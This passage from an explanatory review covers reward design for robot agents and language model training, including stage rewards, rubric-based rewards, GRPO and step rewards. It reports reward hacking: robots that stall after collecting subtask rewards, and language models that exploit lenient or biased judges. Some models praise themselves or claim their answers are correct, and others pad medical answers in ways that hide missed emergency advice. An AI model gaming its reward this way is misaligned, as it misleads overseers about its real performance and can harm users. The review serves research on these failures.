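When a task is split into skills, an instruction can also apply to both the choice of skill and the way the skill is carried out. For "Load the glasses before the plates, and set each one down gently", a reward for the choice of skill can cover the order, and a reward inside the skill can cover the gentle placement. If a single reward covers both, a clumsy movement lowers the credit for a correct choice.

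### Giving every part enough practice

Even correct stage rewards don't ensure that the agent practises the later stages. In the phone-packing experiment of Zhou and colleagues, an agent trained with stage rewards remained weak at the last stage until training started equally often from every stage.

Practising only the weak stage was not enough either. When training always started near the last stage, the robot closed the box in all 10 trials that got that far, but it placed the phone in only 13 of 18 and handled the lid correctly in 10 of 13. Overall success was 50%, compared with 75% when it practised every stage equally.

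Starting from every stage also sped up training, because the attempts were shorter and each training update took 28 minutes instead of 121. Each update contained fewer useful comparisons between attempts, but training still produced about 1.6 times as many per hour. The world model was also less reliable in long attempts, where objects moved or vanished and it overestimated how often the robot completed the later stages.

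The designers used the stages to choose starting points and rewards, then tested one policy on the whole task. The robot's only instruction throughout training and testing was "Pack the phone", with no mention of the stages.

SCALAR's restarts had a similar effect. Without them, the agent spent less than 5% of its training steps on entering the Gnomish Mines, because getting there took up most of each episode. Frequent restarts raised the share to over 60%. But when nearly every episode started from a saved point, the agent adapted to that map, and its success rate was 12 to 18 percentage points lower in testing than in training. The designer should therefore save starting points from many different episodes and still run some episodes from the beginning.

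### What can still go wrong

A language model can get the list of subtasks wrong in ways that the agent's experience doesn't correct. SCALAR was good at correcting wrong quantities. When Zabounidis and colleagues changed the game so that an iron pickaxe needed two pieces of iron instead of one, success at collecting a diamond fell to 5.4% with the old description and recovered to 86.1% after correction. SCALAR also found that an agent has to eat, drink and sleep while waiting for a plant to ripen, which the manual didn't mention. But GPT-5 started with the right general outline of the game, in which wood is needed for tools and tools are needed for mining. Zabounidis and colleagues leave open whether the method would work if that outline were wrong.

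The agent can also collect stage rewards without finishing the task. Yin and colleagues saw some robots earn several subtask rewards and then stand still until time ran out. Each subtask gave its reward only once, so standing still earned nothing more. These robots may not have learned the next subtask. If so, they need more practice at it rather than a different reward.

RoboLongR has a more serious version of this problem. It gives the robot its progress score as a reward at every step, and success ends the episode without a bonus. At a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that holds a score of 0.8 for another 300 steps receives a discounted total of about 76, while one that finishes on the next step receives at most 1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the reward can favour long, unfinished attempts. If three attempts in a row score above 0.65 but fail, they train the reward model to score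 all three lower, which also lowers the score for the parts the robot did correctly. Rewarding only changes in progress, with a bonus for success, would remove much of the incentive to delay.

Splitting a task into subtasks may leave out useful behaviour. The best agents without skills entered Craftax's dungeon in over 90% of episodes, compared with 58.4% for SCALAR. The agents without skills had earned rewards for fighting zombies and skeletons outside, and that experience helped them survive inside. SCALAR skipped these fights because winning them isn't required to enter the dungeon.

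A fixed plan also prevents an agent from doing two things at once. SCALAR's agent looks for the entrance to the Gnomish Mines only after it has killed eight orcs, although it could search while fighting. Its skills can also refer only to things that the designers included in the game's state description. The NetHack agent that had no skill for dropping gold had a similar limit.

Splitting a task can also easily lose requirements that apply to the whole task. If the instruction is "pack a lunch without spilling anything", no single subtask corresponds to "without spilling". The designer has to add the condition to every subtask's reward or check it separately throughout the episode.

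A policy that has learned to complete tasks split into parts may not be able to recombine those parts for new tasks. On 16 kitchen tasks outside its training, StructRL succeeded in 4.8% of episodes, compared with 3.5% before reinforcement learning.

### Choosing a remedy

The symptoms can overlap, so it helps to test the reward on a few known episodes before changing how the agent trains.

| Symptom | What to try |
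|---|---|
| The reward is high for the wrong object, a missed grasp or a setback that a person can see | A better judge, or an exact test of the state |
| Two episodes end in the same situation, but only one followed the instruction | Memory, such as flags or a reward machine |
| The reward is correct but hardly changes until late in the task, or the agent never gets past one part | Stages with their own rewards, and practice from the start of each stage |
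| The agent can learn each part, but learning one undoes another, or many tasks need the same parts | Separate skills, trained so that each prepares for the next |

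## Written principles, rubrics and final-outcome rewards in language model training

Developers also train language models on rewards that come from text. The model is the agent, each word or tool call it produces is an action, and the state is all the text so far. A judge can therefore read a complete answer or transcript before scoring it, which removes most of the memory problem in NetHack, where the screen at Delphi looks the same whatever the agent did earlier. But the judge still has to condense many requirements into one number that the model has to learn from.

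Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer i receives a reward r_i. Its *advantage* is

A_i = r_i − (mean reward of the group)

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward for the group of answers to the same prompt. With rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the mean is 0.5 and the advantages are 0.4, 0, −0.1 and −0.3. Some versions also divide by the group's standard deviation. Training makes every word of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all the answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

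### From principles to a preference model

In 2022 Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, a method that trains a model to avoid harmful answers using a short list of written principles instead of human labels for harm. The model first criticises and rewrites its own answers in the light of a principle, and learns to imitate the rewritten versions. Reinforcement learning then works as follows:

1. The model writes two answers to a prompt.
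2. A language model reads both, along with a principle drawn at random from the list, and chooses the better answer.
3. Developers fit a preference model to many such choices, much as in Motif, and to people's choices about which answers are more helpful.
4. The model trains on the preference model's score.

Each comparison concerns one principle, but the preference model gives a single score for all the principles, and that score is the reward. Nobody explicitly sets how much each principle counts. A principle counts for more if it applies to many prompts or if the judge applies it consistently.

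In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a text that explains the reasons behind them. It uses this text in training, but that alone does not show that one reward covers all of the text.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces a newer kind of reward back to Constitutional AI. Constitutional AI used the same principles for every prompt, whereas the newer methods use a separate list of criteria, called a *rubric*, for each one.

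### From a rubric to one number

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, usually with a reference answer as a guide. In one version of their method, a judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Here c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. The weight w_j is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a typical mistake.

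Suppose a user reports chest pain and a numb left arm. The table applies these weights to an invented rubric and two answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains that this may be a heart attack | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Tells the user to sit down and rest | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Suggests unlocking the front door | 0.3 | Yes | No |
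| Suggests having a list of medicines ready | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Both answers get a reward of 2.0/3.0 = 0.67, so GRPO treats them as equally good, although only answer B calls for help. Summing the judge's scores discards the information that distinguishes the two answers.

The split into criteria still has benefits. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, point out that partial credit can rank bad, mediocre and nearly complete answers when none is fully correct. Adding up several judgements also averages out some of the judge's mistakes. If the errors on the criteria are independent and each has variance τ², the variance of the reward is τ²/M, where

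M = (Σ w_j)² / Σ w_j²

In the example, M = 9/2.16 = 4.2, so the typical error is about half that of a single judgement. Errors that the judge makes on every criterion do not shrink this way.

### Rubrics compared with one overall rating

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than adding up separate verdicts. The table shows how models trained on such ratings scored on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

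| What the judge had besides the answer | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8 |

The fairest comparisons are between judges with similar information. The rubric raised the score from 23.9% to 32.0% when the judge had no reference answer, and from 31.7% to 35.9% when it had one. Every judge in the table gave one overall rating, so the gain came from giving the judge criteria, not from scoring each criterion separately.

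These results call for caution because HealthBench scores responses against rubrics, which favours models trained on rubrics, and because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the answers in the main experiments. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with known answers, the relative gain from rubric rewards over a plain rating was up to 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

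### When the points add up to a worse answer

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested what happens when a model can make up for a missed decision with easier points. It trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical prompts and scored its answers in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each prompt. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. The table shows averages over three training runs.

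| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate verdicts | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same sum, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Credit for a group of criteria only if all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One rating for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Training on the sum improved coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Shorter answers did hardly any better, so length alone does not explain the drop in appropriateness.

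The amount a criterion adds to the sum doesn't depend on how hard it is to meet. Before training, the researchers edited the starting model's answers to see how the reward would change. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, about the same size of change as a harmless rewording caused.

Grouping the criteria makes it harder for an answer to make up for a serious omission. In the chest-pain example, suppose the first two criteria form one group and the other three form another. Answer A fails the first group and gets 1.3/3.0 = 0.43. Answer B fails the second group and gets 1.7/3.0 = 0.57, so it now ranks above A.

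But neither grouping nor a single rating brought appropriateness back to its starting level. The single rating recovered about 38% of the loss. The summed reward's effect on appropriateness also varied by subject, with a fall of 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but a rise of 16.0 in creative writing.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) still sums the rewards from each criterion but introduces the criteria one at a time. Training adds a new criterion every 100 steps and gives it half the weight. The older criteria share the other half equally, so with four criteria the newest has a weight of 1/2 and the others have 1/6 each. For each criterion, a frozen copy of the starting model compares the stories in a group, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.

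On FictionBench, a story-writing test, this model beat the starting model in 73.9% of comparisons. A model trained on scores for the whole rubric at once did so in 57.5%. The experiment changed both the schedule and the form of judging, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the gap. On another writing benchmark, the advantage was tiny (80.9 against 80.3).

### How models exploit the judge

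A model can raise its reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes. To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the training judge with a panel of three stronger models. Every 25 steps, they measured how many of the criteria for which the trained model had newly gained credit were rejected by all three panel models.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rejected share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement, only implied a claim, or was merely on roughly the right topic.

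Using a stronger judge solved only part of the problem. After medical training with that judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the rubrics themselves caused the problem, because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. This imbalance may explain some of the loss that grouping the criteria did not recover in the previous experiment. However, the evidence is correlational, and they trained only one model per setting.

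Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran a cleaner test by planting known biases in a judge. One bias, for example, added 0.5 to the score of any answer that contained self-praise. Models learned to exploit the planted bias in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. They tended to start sooner when the rewarded feature was already common in good answers.

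The starting model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training with the normal judge raised this to 47.4, but training with the judge that favoured self-praise lowered it to 36.1 because the model exploited that preference.

Similar behaviour arises without a planted bias. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes models that earned high rubric scores by claiming that their answers were correct. The mean score fell from 0.83 to 0.42 under a second grader instructed not to reward such claims alone.

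Changing the reward during training can make it harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of the criteria from the reward at each step, but scores every answer to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria. This improved scores from an independent judge by up to 3% on a hard version of HealthBench and 7% on a test of research questions. Dropping 30–50% of the criteria worked best.

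### Similarity to a reference answer

Some developers compute rewards by comparing embeddings instead of asking a judge. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* trains a role-playing model with a cosine reward for describing the video and with BERTScore, which matches words in the model's answer to words in a reference answer by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Other parts of the reward cover the reasoning and the format.

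When the researchers raised the weight on BERTScore from 1.0 to 1.2 and left the other weights at 1.0, the model's score for using visual evidence fell from 74.1 to 71.4, and its score for staying in character fell from 70.5 to 67.3. They suggest that the model started to imitate the wording of the reference and did the rest of the task less well. This is plausible because a good reply can differ a lot from the reference, but each setting had only one training run.

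### One reward at the end

The strongest evidence that a single reward can work on complex tasks comes from language models that use tools. In TravelPlanner, a model has to search for flights, hotels and restaurants and then write an itinerary. A plan succeeds only if it meets every constraint, including the budget, the user's preferences and common-sense rules such as no overlapping journeys.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, first fine-tuned models on about 1,200 successful examples, which averaged nine tool calls. They then trained the models with several rewards, all given at the end of the attempt. The table shows success rates in percent on 1,000 test queries.

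| Model size (parameters) | Pretrained | After examples | Reward for success only | Partial credit | Partial credit, then success only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.0 | 6.9 | 33.8 | 33.1 | 34.9 |
| 3 billion | 0.0 | 12.2 | 46.6 | 47.0 | 49.9 |
| 7 billion | 0.1 | 19.7 | 60.9 | 62.8 | 57.0 |

A single all-or-nothing reward at least tripled the success rate at every size. Partial credit changed the rate by no more than two points, which could be chance. So one reward was enough to learn a task with many parts, at least over about nine tool calls, which is far fewer than the thousands of moves in a NetHack game.

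The reward was also unusually reliable because a program could check whether the finished itinerary met the constraints. The model therefore had little opportunity to earn reward for a bad itinerary from a lenient judge.

### Why the starting policy matters

A pretrained model starts with a much better chance of completing a task than an agent that acts at random, because pretraining and examples can raise its chance of getting each step right before it receives any reward. In a nine-step task, raising the chance of success at each step from 50% to 90% raises the chance of completing all nine from 0.2% to 39%.

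GRPO needs at least one success in a group to learn from an all-or-nothing reward. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains a success is

1 − (1 − p)⁸

At p = 0.01%, this share is 0.08%, so almost every group is useless. The share rises to 44% at p = 6.9%, the smallest model's success rate after fine-tuning, and to 83% at p = 19.7%. The true shares are lower because successes cluster on the easier queries, but the starting policy clearly affects them.

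*Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained larger models on the same benchmark without the fine-tuning step. An 8-billion-parameter model began with a success rate of 0.0%. Its training collapsed in all five runs when only success was rewarded, but it reached 39.9% with partial credit. A 32-billion-parameter model began at 0.6%, a rate at which about 5% of groups contain a success, and reached at least 42% with every reward tested.

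Wu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model therefore learned from a reward that a model five times its size failed to learn from. The examples probably explain the difference, though the two experiments also used different model families and numbers of training queries.

### Rewards for each step

With a single final reward, GRPO treats every action in an attempt alike. If a successful attempt contains two pointless searches, GRPO makes those searches more likely too, and only comparisons across many attempts can correct this. *ProCredit* (2026) points out that a final reward discards information about how much progress the agent made and when.

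Step rewards address this directly. In *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), a judge looks at each action and what happened next. The reward for a step is

o + (r₁ + … + r_m)/m

where o is the final outcome and r₁ to r_m are independent judgements of that step. A useful search can then earn more than a pointless one even if the whole attempt fails. *OpenClaw-RL* cites an earlier system, RLAnything, in which adding step rewards to the final reward consistently beat the final reward alone. The tests covered agents that operate graphical interfaces, play text games and write code.

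A reward for the final outcome is not always enough, even after fine-tuning on examples. In *HISR* (2026), models that had already learned from expert examples improved only slightly when trained on the final outcome, and some got worse on VirtualHome, a simulated household. *HISR* attributes this to the credit assignment problem.

But step rewards can require a lot of labelling. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language model agents, cites a comparison on maths problems in which feedback on each reasoning step worked significantly better than feedback on the final answer, but needed 800,000 human labels. A language model can replace the human labellers, but *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) notes that this adds computation and makes training depend on the quality of that model.

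*RSPO* (2026) warns that step rewards can also conflict with the final outcome. An agent that gets a small reward for every search that looks relevant may gain more by continuing to search than by answering, as with reward flooding in generated code. Averaging the step rewards over the attempt would remove the incentive to keep searching, but the judge could still favour searches that look relevant over those that lead to the answer.
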